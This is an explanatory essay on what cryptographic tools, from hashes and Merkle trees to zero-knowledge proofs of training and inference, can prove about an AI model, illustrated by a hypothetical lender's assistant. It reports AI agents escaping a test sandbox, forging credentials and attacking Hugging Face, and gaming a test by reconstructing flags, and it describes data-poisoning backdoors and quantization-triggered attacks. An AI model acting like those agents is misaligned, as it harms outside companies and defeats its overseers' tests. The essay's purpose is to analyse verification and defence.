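# Can cryptographic verification show that an AI model behaves as intended?

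## What a cryptographic check establishes, and what "behaves as intended" asks for

Cryptographic verification lets one party check another's claim without taking their word for it. Software publishers use it to show customers that a download arrived unaltered, and web browsers use it to check that a site belongs to the organisation whose name it carries. Researchers and companies have since applied the same tools to the files that hold an AI model, the process that trained it, and the answers it gives. How far these tools can help show that a model behaves as intended is a harder question, because that is a different kind of claim.

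A model's weights are the learned numbers that, together with its architecture, determine the function it computes. They are stored in a file, and checking whether the file is intact only requires comparing its bytes, all of which are available. The model's behaviour is the function's output for every possible input, including inputs nobody has tried yet.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face at first knew only that an autonomous agent system was responsible, not which model was behind it. A check of model identity could have identified the model. It would presumably have passed, since OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces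 the conduct to habits the models picked up in training and to the set-up of the tests, not to tampering with the weights.

A model's weights W determine a function F. An integrity check compares W with a reference copy, whereas a claim about behaviour covers F(x) for every input x. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the units in which it reads text), there are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible messages of just 20 tokens, which is too many for anyone to try.

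The integrity check is still worth having. Because W determines F, what a tester learns about F remains true as long as the weights and the software around them have not changed. Without the check, no one can confirm that a test result applies to the model in use. The software around the weights needs the same care, because the same W can behave quite differently in a different setting. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the models ran without the cyber safeguards, standing instructions and automatic review that surround its released products.

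A hypothetical lender runs an AI assistant that answers customers' questions about loans and sends them emails. It uses a language model that the lender bought from a supplier and then trained further on its own past correspondence. The lender would rather not publish the weights, but its regulator, outside auditor and customers would all like some assurance about what the assistant does. What could the lender prove to them?

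### Hashes, signatures and Merkle trees

The simplest tool is the hash, a short fingerprint of a file. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), the US federal standard, specifies several hash algorithms. SHA-256, used in the examples below, accepts any file shorter than 2⁶⁴ bits (over two million terabytes, so any model fits) and returns 256 bits. A hash is useful only if it is computationally infeasible to find a file that matches a given hash, or to find two different files with the same hash. If the supplier publishes the hash of its model and the lender computes the same value from its own copy, the lender has the supplier's file.

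A hash depends only on a model's bytes, not on how the model behaves. Changing the last decimal place of one weight out of billions will almost certainly change the hash, though no customer could tell the difference in use. Replacing the whole model with a malicious one will also change the hash, and the mismatch will look the same.

A matching hash also does not show who published the reference value, but a digital signature can show who signed the file. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the signer hashes the file and combines the hash with a private key to produce the signature. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key, which the signer publishes. A valid signature establishes that the holder of the private key signed this data and that nobody has altered it since. The recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence, so the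 signer cannot easily deny it later.

All of this depends on the private key staying secret, and NIST warns that following the standard does not guarantee that the system using the signatures is secure. The Hugging Face incident provides two examples. On 26 June, according to OpenAI, an agent sent a forged administrator token with an invalid signature to Artifactory, a server that distributes software packages inside OpenAI, and a flaw in the server made it return a new token with a valid signature. On 13 July, agents obtained the server's signing key and used it to forge administrator credentials. A verifier checking only signatures would have accepted both the new token and the forged credentials.

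Signing a single file is easy, but a long list needs a more efficient method, such as a Merkle tree. Suppose the lender's assistant has sent 1,048,576 (2²⁰) emails. The lender hashes each email, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, is left. It publishes the root. A customer now wants proof that the email she received is in the record. There are 20 levels of pairing between her email and the root, and at each level she needs the hash paired with hers, called the sibling, which she can't compute herself. She hashes her email, combines the result with the first sibling and hashes again, then repeats this with each remaining sibling. If her email is in the record, the final hash matches the published root. The 20 siblings take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each, and she doesn't need to read anyone else's emails.

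*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) specifies this construction for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. It also adds different prefixes to single entries and pairs before hashing, so that nobody can pass off an intermediate hash as an entry. A second kind of proof shows that a later version of the log still contains the earlier version unchanged, and for a log of this size it requires at most 21 hashes. A public log that lets outsiders detect changes to past entries through such checks is called a transparency log. According to Laurie and colleagues, the logs let interested parties find out about bad certificates but do not stop anyone from issuing them. Likewise, the customer's 640 bytes prove that her email is in the tree, but not that the email's information about her loan was true or that the lender included every email.

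### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

The lender wants to keep its weights private, which makes it harder to prove anything about them. A commitment is the first half of the solution. The lender computes a value c = Commit(m; r) from the data m (here the weights) and a random number r, and publishes c. The commitment is hiding, meaning that c reveals nothing about the weights, and binding, meaning that the lender cannot later open the same c to different weights. Hiding requires the random number, because without it anyone could uncover a secret yes or no by hashing both words and seeing which one matched.

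*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how this is useful with an insurer whose model has passed an audit. Customers have reason to worry that the insurer will use a different model to decide their claims. If the insurer published a commitment at the time of the audit, which ties it to one model, it can later prove that each decision came from that model. The lender could do the same.

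A zero-knowledge proof is a procedure by which a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) lists three properties it must have. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince an honest verifier of a true statement. Soundness means that no prover can get a false statement past the check, except with negligible probability, though in many practical systems this holds only against provers with realistic amounts of computing power. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

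*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to apply this to a model. The prover first rewrites the program as a circuit, C, which is a long sequence of additions and multiplications on whole numbers modulo a large prime. It then proves that it knows a secret w for which C(x, w) = y. For the lender, x would be the customer's question and the published commitment, w would be the weights and the random number used to make the commitment, and y would be the assistant's answer.

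Proving that someone knows a value is different from proving that the value exists. Balan and colleagues illustrate the difference with SHA-256. There are 2²⁵⁷ inputs of 257 bits and only 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, so at least two inputs must share a hash. It is trivial to prove that such a pair exists, but infeasible to produce one. Similarly, the customer wants a proof that the lender holds the particular weights it committed to, and that those weights gave her answer. A proof that some weights exist which would give that answer is almost useless to her.

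### Six claims about one assistant

With these tools in hand the lender might try to prove any of six things. In the lender's own words:

1. "These are the bytes." The file on our server is the one our supplier released and our auditor examined. A hash and a signature are enough for this.
2. "We trained it this way." We started from that model, used this code and this data, and got these weights. This is a claim about history, and a model with an accurately recorded history can still give terrible advice.
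3. "This model gave this answer." For one question x and one answer y, F(x) = y. If the answer was wrong, the proof shows that the committed model gave a wrong answer.
4. "It passed this test." On a particular finite set of questions the model scored above some threshold. Scores need not carry over: Luck and colleagues built a model that could prove over 99% accuracy on the audit data and managed less than 30% on fresh samples of the same kind.
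5. "It never does X, on any input." This covers all 10¹⁰⁰ short messages and the longer ones as well.
6. "We recorded every action." This is about the system around the model, and it has two parts which are easy to run together: that nobody changed the entries, and that no entry is missing.

The claims about bytes and training do not concern outputs. The claim about an answer covers the output for one input, the claim about a test covers perhaps a few thousand, and the claim about "any input" covers every possible one. The claim about records covers the assistant's real behaviour, but only what it has already done.

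Proving one claim about a model does not prove the next. Balan and colleagues divide a model's life into stages, from raw data through training and evaluation to use, and propose linking the proof for each stage to the proof for the stage before. As of 2025 they knew of no one who had built the whole chain. With a complete chain, a customer could confirm that her answer came from a specific model, trained by a specific algorithm on a specific dataset. She would still not know whether the answer was good, or whether it was the sort of answer the lender wanted the assistant to give.

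### Intentions and specifications

None of the six claims is "the assistant behaves as intended". To establish that, somebody has to write a specification, a statement of the intention precise enough for a procedure to decide whether the model met it. Auditors in other fields already work this way; Scaramuzza and colleagues note that an audit by definition needs a predefined baseline, which may consist of technical requirements, legal requirements or voluntary ethical principles. For a cryptographic proof, the baseline also has to be a program, so whatever people mean by "accurate" or "fair" must be written into it beforehand. In the formal scheme of Luck and colleagues, this program is called the "certification predicate". It takes the model, the training data and the audit data and returns 1 or 0, and the lender proves that it returned 1 for the model and data the lender committed to.

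Suppose the lender intends that the assistant never mislead a customer about the cost of a loan. A first specification might require any answer that mentions a monthly payment to state the annual percentage rate too, which a program can check. But an answer can follow this rule and still mislead the customer by quoting the rate for a cheaper loan than the one being discussed. A harmless answer can also break the rule. For example, "your monthly payment leaves your account on the 1st" doesn't need to include the rate.

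The lender might instead have a second model rate each answer as misleading or not. The second model is also a program, so it could serve as the specification. But the lender could then prove only that the second model returned "not misleading", and that model makes mistakes too.

Emails are more promising, because the rule "The assistant sends email only to addresses in the customer file" is exact and close to what the lender means. It still allows the assistant to send one customer's loan statement to another, since both addresses are in the file. The lender can fix that by requiring the address to belong to the customer whose account the email concerns. Specifications can improve in this way, and for narrow matters they can get very good. But a person has to notice each fault before it can be fixed, and nothing in the proof will reveal it.

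A sound proof establishes that the model meets the specification. To conclude that the model does what was intended, the lender must also assume that anything meeting the specification does what was intended. No proof system can establish that assumption, because the intention has no formal statement to put into a circuit. If it had one, that statement would be the specification. Soundness protects the verifier from accepting a false claim that the model meets the specification, but not from relying on a specification that leaves out something important.

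Contracts, school exams and ordinary software tests have the same weakness, but a zero-knowledge proof makes it harder to spot. An auditor who reads a thousand of the assistant's answers with a checklist may notice something odd that is not on the list. Verifying a zero-knowledge proof doesn't give the auditor that chance, because the proof is designed to reveal only that the answers satisfied the checklist.

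Many machine learning systems have met a specification as written without doing what their designers intended. OpenAI describes a boat-racing game in which the agent earned points for hitting targets, and learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite the 2015 Volkswagen scandal, a similar case but with deliberate deceit, in which the software behaved differently under audit conditions than in production. A proof of the boat's score or the cars' test readings would have been correct, but it would not have shown that either system behaved as intended.

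In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which asks an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret string called a flag. According to OpenAI, most of the agents on the message board already had the right flag, because they had worked out from public code how to reconstruct it without doing the exercise. OpenAI's grader did not check how an agent got its flag, so an agent that cheated could still have produced a valid proof that its flag was correct. The published version of the test also required the agent to use the intended weakness in the software. Some agents had read about this requirement and believed that it applied to them. In many cases they kept attacking Hugging Face for days after finding the flag, trying to meet a requirement that was not in OpenAI's grader. Neither version of the test required agents to leave other companies'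 computers alone, presumably because the isolated environment was supposed to prevent such attacks.

### Two expectations

Some people expect verifiable records to make AI trustworthy. Aguirre and Millet (2024) argue for this in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, and the security company Mithril Security. A supplier can train its model on the questions in a safety test, or build a model that behaves well during testing and badly afterwards. Outsiders currently have to take the supplier's word for how it trained the model. Repeating the training doesn't help, because two runs on identical code and data can produce different weights. Aguirre and Millet therefore propose using a security chip in the training machine to tie the finished weights to the code and data used to produce them.

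This is a good argument for keeping records, and a regulator who suspects that a model has seen the test in advance would struggle without them. But Aguirre and Millet also write that a verifier could confirm that the training "did not introduce any backdoors", meaning hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour. Confirming that takes more than an accurate record. If the lender's record correctly shows that the model was trained on 40,000 past conversations, and 200 of these teach it to push expensive insurance on anyone who mentions a new baby, the auditor knows which conversations to search. Somebody still has to find the 200 and recognise what they teach. Aguirre and Millet acknowledge this in their limitations, where they list the detection of poisoned models and datasets as future work, along with any training beyond the final adjustment of an existing model.

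The other expectation is that cryptography cannot address behaviour at all. On this view, hashes and proofs can establish facts about data and computation, but never that a model behaves "as intended", because that depends on what people want. The audit result of Luck and colleagues gives this view some support, as does the previous section's discussion of specifications.

Taken literally, though, it is too strong. How often a model is right on a certain kind of question is a fact about its behaviour. Luck and colleagues break existing schemes for certifying this, but they also describe a protocol under which a model that passes the audit must have the certified property on the whole population of questions that the test was drawn from, up to a small error that the auditor can calculate. The main requirement is that the test questions be independent of the model and its training data. A lender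 that followed such a protocol would have proved something to the auditor about answers its assistant has not yet given, without revealing the model's weights.

Someone still has to choose the property and the population of questions. A proof can cover "accurate on questions like last year's", but it can't cover "treats customers decently" until someone writes down what that means, and the lender and its regulator may well disagree about the wording.

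## Records of where a model came from and how it was trained

The lender and its regulator should find it easier to agree on how the lender made its assistant than on what "treats customers decently" means, because an account of how it was made is about files, programs and dates. That account is the model's lineage, the recorded chain of data, code and earlier models behind its weights. An auditor who trusts the lineage knows where the weights came from, and might hope to infer how the model will behave.

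### Building the record

The lender starts with the supplier's model and trains it further on 40,000 past conversations, a stage known as fine-tuning. It saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals. To build the record, the lender hashes the supplier's file, the training script and its settings, every checkpoint and the finished weights. It puts the conversations in a Merkle tree and records the root. It then writes and signs a short statement for each stage, listing the hashes of that stage's inputs and outputs.

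Each statement also contains the hash of the previous one. If the lender later removes 200 embarrassing conversations, the dataset no longer matches its root. If the lender edits the data statement to fit, that statement's hash no longer matches the copy in the training statement. But the lender holds the signing key, so it could discard the whole chain and sign a new, consistent one. It therefore enters each statement in a transparency log that somebody else runs, so that anyone can see that an earlier version existed.

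Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, describes a chain of records that runs from the training data to the customer. The chain starts with the Merkle root of the training data, followed by signed statements about the weights, any quantized copy (one with the weights rounded to save memory) and the particular installation that serves the model. That installation then signs every answer. A customer could follow the hashes from the signature on her answer back to the training data, checking each signature on the way. Sharif acknowledges that anyone who obtains the provider's main key can forge the entire chain.

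Sharif's document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It is one person's proposal from March 2026, not a standard, and was due to expire on 2 October 2026.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry standards group, has more experience with such records, since some cameras and image generators already attach its signed labels to pictures. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends the labels to models by listing the files that went into a model as its "ingredients". The ingredients of a fine-tuned model are the base model and the fine-tuning dataset, each of which can have its own label. The ingredients of a checkpoint are the previous checkpoint and the training data. C2PA warns that an attacker can poison a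 model by changing only the order of the training data, so even a correct list of files is an incomplete record of the training.

Signing these statements requires keys, which a company may have to guard for years. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, avoid this by adapting Sigstore, a system for signing software. The publisher's computer creates a new pair of keys. The publisher logs in with an account such as Google or Microsoft, and Sigstore issues a certificate, typically valid for about ten minutes, that ties the public key to that account. The publisher signs the model's hash and sends the signature and certificate to Sigstore's transparency log, which returns a Merkle proof that the log contains the entry. Nobody needs the private key after that. To forge a signature, a thief would have to take over the account, and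 a publisher that watches the log could spot any signature it did not make.

Signing a model takes little time. On a large server, Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed and signed the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an openly available language model, in about 1.5 seconds. The 405-billion-parameter version, at 2.3 terabytes, took 32 minutes. However, few publishers sign their models. Fewer than 2% of the models on Hugging Face use the site's older signing feature.

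### What the hash leaves open

Meiklejohn and colleagues write that a user can't learn anything about what a model does from signing alone. Different hashes don't show that two models behave differently, either. Suppose one layer of the lender's model contains 4,096 units. If the lender reorders them and keeps each unit's incoming and outgoing weights attached to it, the model will compute the same function apart from tiny rounding differences. The number of possible orders has about 13,000 digits, and practically every order gives a different file with a different hash.

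A worse problem is that a record can be correct in every entry and still describe a bad model. Sharif cites research from 2025 in which attackers prepared models that seemed harmless at full precision but misbehaved once their weights were rounded (quantized), with a success rate of 88.7%. If the lender bought such a model, it could round the weights with a standard tool, hash both versions and sign a statement linking them, and every hash and signature would be correct. Sharif's draft also asks for the rounding error in each layer, since unusually large errors may reveal an attack. But if the attacker chose the original weights so that ordinary rounding would produce the bad behaviour, the errors would look ordinary too. The draft treats methods of verifying behaviour as out of scope.

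### Entries that were never true

Nothing described so far stops the lender from lying. Sharif's sample record for a training dataset covers 15 million documents. It lists all of them as licensed and none as flagged in a screening for poisoned documents. The company that issues the record fills in both entries. A customer can confirm that this company signed the record and that nobody has edited it since, but neither check shows whether the documents are licensed.

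C2PA's guidance includes a sample record for a medical imaging model that gives the same SHA-256 hash for the model's structure, its weights and its training data, which can't be right for three different files. The hashes are evidently placeholders, and anyone who fetched the files would notice the error, but a signature on the record would still verify.

Some projects put lineage records on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly and that no single party can easily rewrite or take offline. Balan and colleagues describe one called DECORAIT, which stores C2PA labels so that people can recover an image's history after someone has stripped the label off. Storing records this way helps prevent their loss but doesn't make them true. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that a blockchain can confirm that a weather report came from a particular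 website, but not that it actually rained. Similarly, if the lender enters a false list of conversations, the ledger will preserve the false list.

The lender can improve on a bare list by committing to the training data with a "zero-knowledge set", as Meiklejohn and colleagues propose. This lets the lender prove whether a particular item is in the set without revealing the rest. A newspaper could then ask whether its article is there. The proof only compares exact entries, so a copy with one comma moved would count as a different article. The proof also doesn't show that the lender trained on that set and nothing else. For that, the auditor still has only the lender's signed statement.

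### Replaying the training

Aguirre and Millet pointed out that repeating the training, the obvious way to check the lender's word, may not give the same result even if the lender was honest. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the answer. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, because the first sum is rounded to 100,000,000, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1. A graphics processor (GPU) may add thousands of numbers in whatever order its parallel units finish. The resulting differences are usually far smaller than in this example, but they can build up because each training step starts from the weights produced by the last.

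An older scheme, proof-of-learning, gets around this with checkpoints. The trainer stores them and the data used between them. A verifier picks an interval, loads the checkpoint at its start, repeats that part of the training and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Differences have less time to build up over one interval, and the verifier accepts a result that is close enough. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a related scheme, proof-of-training-data, in 2023. According to Meiklejohn and colleagues, the trainer in that scheme provides a transcript of the run, which should convince the verifier that a particular dataset and algorithm led to the final weights.

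How much this proves depends on how much of the training the verifier repeats. Suppose the lender's run has 100 intervals of 400 conversations each, and the auditor replays ten of them at random. If the lender used undeclared data in 30 intervals, the auditor has a 98% chance of picking at least one of them. But 200 conversations that push insurance on new parents would fit into a single interval, which the auditor has only a 10% chance of picking. A dishonest trainer can also hide small changes within the margin that the verifier allows for rounding, or look for false data that would lead to nearly the same checkpoints. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) therefore describes the guarantee as statistical rather than cryptographic.

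Another drawback is that the auditor needs the customers' conversations and the model's weights to replay anything, and the lender wants to keep both private.

### Proving each step

A zero-knowledge proof of training would let the lender keep both private. Training repeats the same steps many times: run the model on some examples, measure the error, calculate how changing each weight would affect the error, and adjust the weights to reduce it. For example, a model with a single weight, w, might answer the question x with wx. If w is 3 and the training example is the question x = 2 with the correct answer y = 10, the model answers 6, which is 4 too low. If training measures error as the square of this difference, the slope of the error with respect to w is 2x(wx − y) = 2 × 2 × (6 − 10) = −16. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 3 − 0.1 × (−16) = 4.6.

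To prove this step, the lender commits to the old weight, the example and the new weight, and proves that the committed values satisfy

w′ = w − 0.1 × 2x(wx − y).

If the lender claimed a new weight of 4.7, the proof would fail. A chain of these proofs, each starting from the weights the last one ended with, covers the whole run, so nobody has to repeat the training. Rounding is no longer a problem either, because the lender first scales everything to whole numbers, which give the same sum in any order. However, the proof covers training in whole-number arithmetic, which can produce slightly different weights from ordinary training.

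The proof would be equally valid if the correct answer to the question had been 4 and someone had mistyped it as 10.

Garg and colleagues built an early practical version in 2023, but only for logistic regression, a simple statistical method, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to neural networks with a system called Kaizen. *zkLLMPoT* reports that Kaizen takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network that is tiny by current standards. At that rate, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take more than 100 days.

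Fine-tuning a language model can take less computation to prove because much of the model can stay fixed. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights. LoRA might add the product of two thin tables of numbers, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, so training adjusts only 65,536 numbers. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves every part of a LoRA training step for models of up to 13 billion parameters.

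Xia and colleagues, who list this system under its later name, VeriLoRA, report that proving each training step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. If the lender trained on 32 conversations at a time, it would need 1,250 steps to get through all 40,000. If its steps took no longer to prove than those, the proofs would take between 42 and 86 hours on one GPU, which would be feasible for a lender. For the supplier's original training, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take 141 days at the fastest of these rates, and the actual time would be far longer, because original training adjusts every weight and uses much more data in each step.

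Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) call fine-tuning proofs "feasible today" in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*. Their system proves that a model was produced from a public starting point by running a declared training program on a committed dataset. It can also enforce quotas on the data. Xia and colleagues report that the system takes 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs, and that the final check takes under a fifth of a second. They found no reported model size, though, and warn that the performance figures they collected are not directly comparable. I take "feasible" to apply to modest fine-tuning runs.

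The lender might also train its assistant by reinforcement learning. A second network, called a reward model, scores each of the assistant's responses, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The lender's intentions enter the training through those scores. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a score came from a committed reward model and belongs to the request in question. For models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, proving a score takes 50 to 206 seconds, and an auditor can check the proof in 2 to 5 seconds.

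The proof applies to a whole-number version of the reward model. This version and the original agreed on which of two responses was better in 93.5 to 99% of cases. Liao, Xi and colleagues say they do not claim to prove that the reward model is well trained, unbiased or aligned. If the model gives high marks to confident answers about loans whether or not they are correct, the proofs will confirm that it gave those marks.

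Liang and colleagues describe a system they call a proof of training, which proves that a committed model achieves a certain score on text that the auditor chose after the commitment. It doesn't prove any of the training steps, so the computation it needs doesn't depend on how long the training lasted. For a model of 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. The auditor learns nothing about where the model came from, but does learn something about its outputs that a proof of the training steps would not have shown.

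### From the recipe to the behaviour

If proofs of training took little enough computation to cover everything from the supplier's first random weights to the lender's last training step, an auditor would in principle have all the information needed to determine the model's outputs. The data, their order, the code and the random numbers determine the weights, and the weights determine every output. But nobody knows how to predict what a large model will do from its training recipe without training the model and running it. OpenAI presumably had better records of its own training than any outside auditor will get, yet it traced the habits behind the Hugging Face attack only after the attack had happened.

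A small amount of bad data can also matter a great deal. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. They wanted the models to produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

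The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer harmful requests when they came with a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, and the model still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger.

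Souly and colleagues tested no models above 13 billion parameters in these experiments, and today's leading models are probably much larger. The results therefore don't show that about 250 documents are enough to compromise "models of any size", as Sharif's draft states. The figure of 250 is also specific to the gibberish attack, and an attacker who wanted subtler behaviour might need more or fewer documents.

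Even so, the experiment weakens the case for inferring good behaviour from a verified dataset. C2PA's guidance presents hashes as a protection against data poisoning, and they do reveal changes made after the developer signs the dataset. But an attacker can put poisoned pages on the public web beforehand, which the developer then downloads, hashes and signs along with everything else. A zero-knowledge proof of training would still confirm that the model had been trained correctly on that dataset, including the poisoned pages.

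An auditor with access to the data could look for the poisoned documents, but 250 documents in Sharif's sample dataset of 15 million is one in 60,000. An auditor who picked documents at random would have to read about 42,000 of them for an even chance of finding a poisoned one. The auditor would also have to recognise it, which is easy if the page ends in gibberish but not if it is a polite conversation that recommends an unnecessary insurance policy.

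The lender's own proof begins with the supplier's finished model, so it does not cover the data the supplier used. If that data contained a hidden trigger, the lender's fine-tuning may not remove its effect. Souly and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training it on clean data alone. The effect weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned documents.

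Differentially private training is one kind of training for which a verified recipe does limit the outcome. The developer caps the influence of each example on each step and adds random noise. Changing one training example can then multiply the probability that the finished model has a given property, such as pushing insurance on new parents, by at most e^ε, plus a tiny allowance. The value of ε depends on the amount of noise. Xia and colleagues list a system that proves, step by step, that the capping and noise were applied, for models of up to 11.2 million parameters.

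A lender that used such a system could show that no single conversation had much effect on its assistant. But the guarantee weakens quickly for groups of examples. For 250 poisoned examples, the factor becomes e^(250ε), which is about 72 billion even if ε is only 0.1. The guarantee also doesn't limit what the conversations teach collectively, so if most of the lender's staff gave customers bad advice, the assistant can learn to do the same.

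### What the record is good for

Supporters of lineage records can accept all of this and reply that the records become useful once someone has found a fault, a use that doesn't require predicting a model's behaviour from how it was trained.

Suppose customers complain that the assistant pushes insurance on new parents, and the lender has 1,000 checkpoints in its record. Testers can try the middle one, then the middle of whichever half must contain the change, and so on. If the behaviour persists once the model has learned it, they will find the first checkpoint that shows it in about ten tests. The hashes confirm that the checkpoints and data are the real ones. Finding the conversations responsible may take longer. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, models picked up the behaviour only after seeing enough poisoned documents, so the conversations responsible may be scattered through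 all the training data used before that checkpoint. But the testers know what they are looking for, unlike the auditor who read documents at random.

Recalls depend on lineage even more. If the supplier discovers a hidden trigger in its model, every company that fine-tuned that model needs to know. A record that names the original model as an ingredient helps them find out, whereas comparing hashes doesn't, because fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the hash. C2PA recommends labelling intermediate checkpoints for a similar reason, so that people can trace later versions back to a common ancestor.

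The signatures also help settle who was responsible. Meiklejohn and colleagues mention an intern whom ByteDance, TikTok's owner, reportedly fired in 2024 for interfering with a model's training. If each stage has its own signed statement, investigators can see whose account signed for the stage where the trouble began. The supplier or the lender can also show whether the model had the fault when it was delivered.

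A signed log is also useful when a statement in it is false. Suppose the lender declares that it left out all conversations with customers under 18, and a former employee later produces evidence that it did not. No signature check would have caught the lie, but the log still holds the signed and dated declaration, so the lender will find it hard to deny having made it.

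## Proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer

Even a complete lineage record ends with a file of weights on the lender's server. When a customer asks the assistant about her loan, nothing in the text she receives shows that it came from that file. The answer could read well even if the lender had switched to a cheaper model or an intruder had edited it on its way to her.

Provable inference is meant to show that a particular model produced a particular answer, where inference means running a trained model. The lender sends a proof with each answer, and anyone can check it against the lender's published commitment to the model's weights. An auditor could instead run the question through the model again, or the lender could rely on a security chip in its server, but the customer would then have to trust the auditor or the chip's maker.

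### A model in whole numbers

The lender first needs a version of its model that always gives the same output for the same input. The rounding differences that make a training run hard to replay also affect a model's answers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes how the results vary with the GPU software and the batch of requests the server is handling. A language model writes one token at a time, and if two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one it picks. Every later token then depends on that choice.

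So the lender rewrites the model in whole numbers, as it would for a proof of training. With a scale of 1/128, for example, a weight of 0.37 becomes 47, since 47/128 is about 0.367. The lender also fixes a rule for every later rounding. This integer version computes nearly the same function as the original. In Sable, the proof system that Solberg built at the company MoonMath.ai, the numbers that go into the large multiplications have only 8 bits each.

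The proof then works with remainders after division by a large prime, p. If p were 7, 15 and 1 would count as the same number because both leave a remainder of 1, and a dishonest prover could claim that 3 × 5 = 1. Solberg proves limits on every intermediate result so that two different numbers can never be treated as equal. For instance, Sable's prime is 2,130,706,433, and a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can't exceed about 537 million.

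### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. One matrix holds weights and the other holds numbers that represent the text so far. Suppose the prover claims that A times B is C, where each inner bracket is a row:

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]]

B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

Once the prover has committed to C, the verifier picks a random vector, say r = (2, 3), and multiplies both sides of AB = C by it. On the left, Br is (5×2 + 6×3, 7×2 + 8×3) = (28, 38), and A(Br) is (1×28 + 2×38, 3×28 + 4×38) = (104, 236). On the right, Cr is (19×2 + 22×3, 43×2 + 50×3), which is also (104, 236). If the prover had written 51 instead of 50, Cr would have been (104, 239) and the check would have failed.

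This check, called Freivalds' algorithm, dates from the 1970s. It saves no work on a matrix this small, but for two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the full product takes about 69 billion multiplications and the check takes about 50 million.

The prover must not know r in advance. If it did, it could replace the top row of C with (22, 20), because 22×2 + 20×3 is also 104. When r is random, the errors in a false C cancel out for at most one in p of the possible challenges.

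In practice, the prover computes the challenge itself. It hashes everything it has committed to so far, including C, and uses the result as r, so changing C also changes r unpredictably. The finished proof is a file that anyone can check later. However, a dishonest prover could now try one false C after another until it finds one whose r lets it pass, and a chance of one in two billion per attempt is too high to prevent this. Sable therefore draws these challenges from about 2¹²⁴ possible values.

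The customer still can't compute A(Br) herself, because A contains the lender's secret weights. Sable therefore uses sumcheck, a method that reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about a single value from each committed table.

Suppose the weights are (3, 5), the inputs are (2, 4), and the prover claims that 3×2 + 5×4 = 26. The line f(t) = 3 + 2t passes through the two weights at t = 0 and t = 1, and g(t) = 2 + 2t does the same for the inputs. The prover sends their product, h(t) = 6 + 10t + 4t². The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 6 + 20 = 26, then picks a random t, say 10, and calculates h(10) = 506. The prover uses the commitments to show that f(10) = 23 and g(10) = 22, and the verifier checks that 23 × 22 = 506, which matches h(10). To claim a total of 27, the prover would have to send a different h. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so a random t would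 almost certainly expose the false claim. A sum of 4,096 products takes 12 such rounds.

The verifier still learns that f(10) = 23, which is one equation relating two secret weights. A zero-knowledge system masks these values with random numbers, but Sable doesn't. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 Sable proofs would be enough to reveal the weights, so the lender, with a million emails to prove, couldn't use Sable as it stands and keep its weights private.

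### Looking up the other steps

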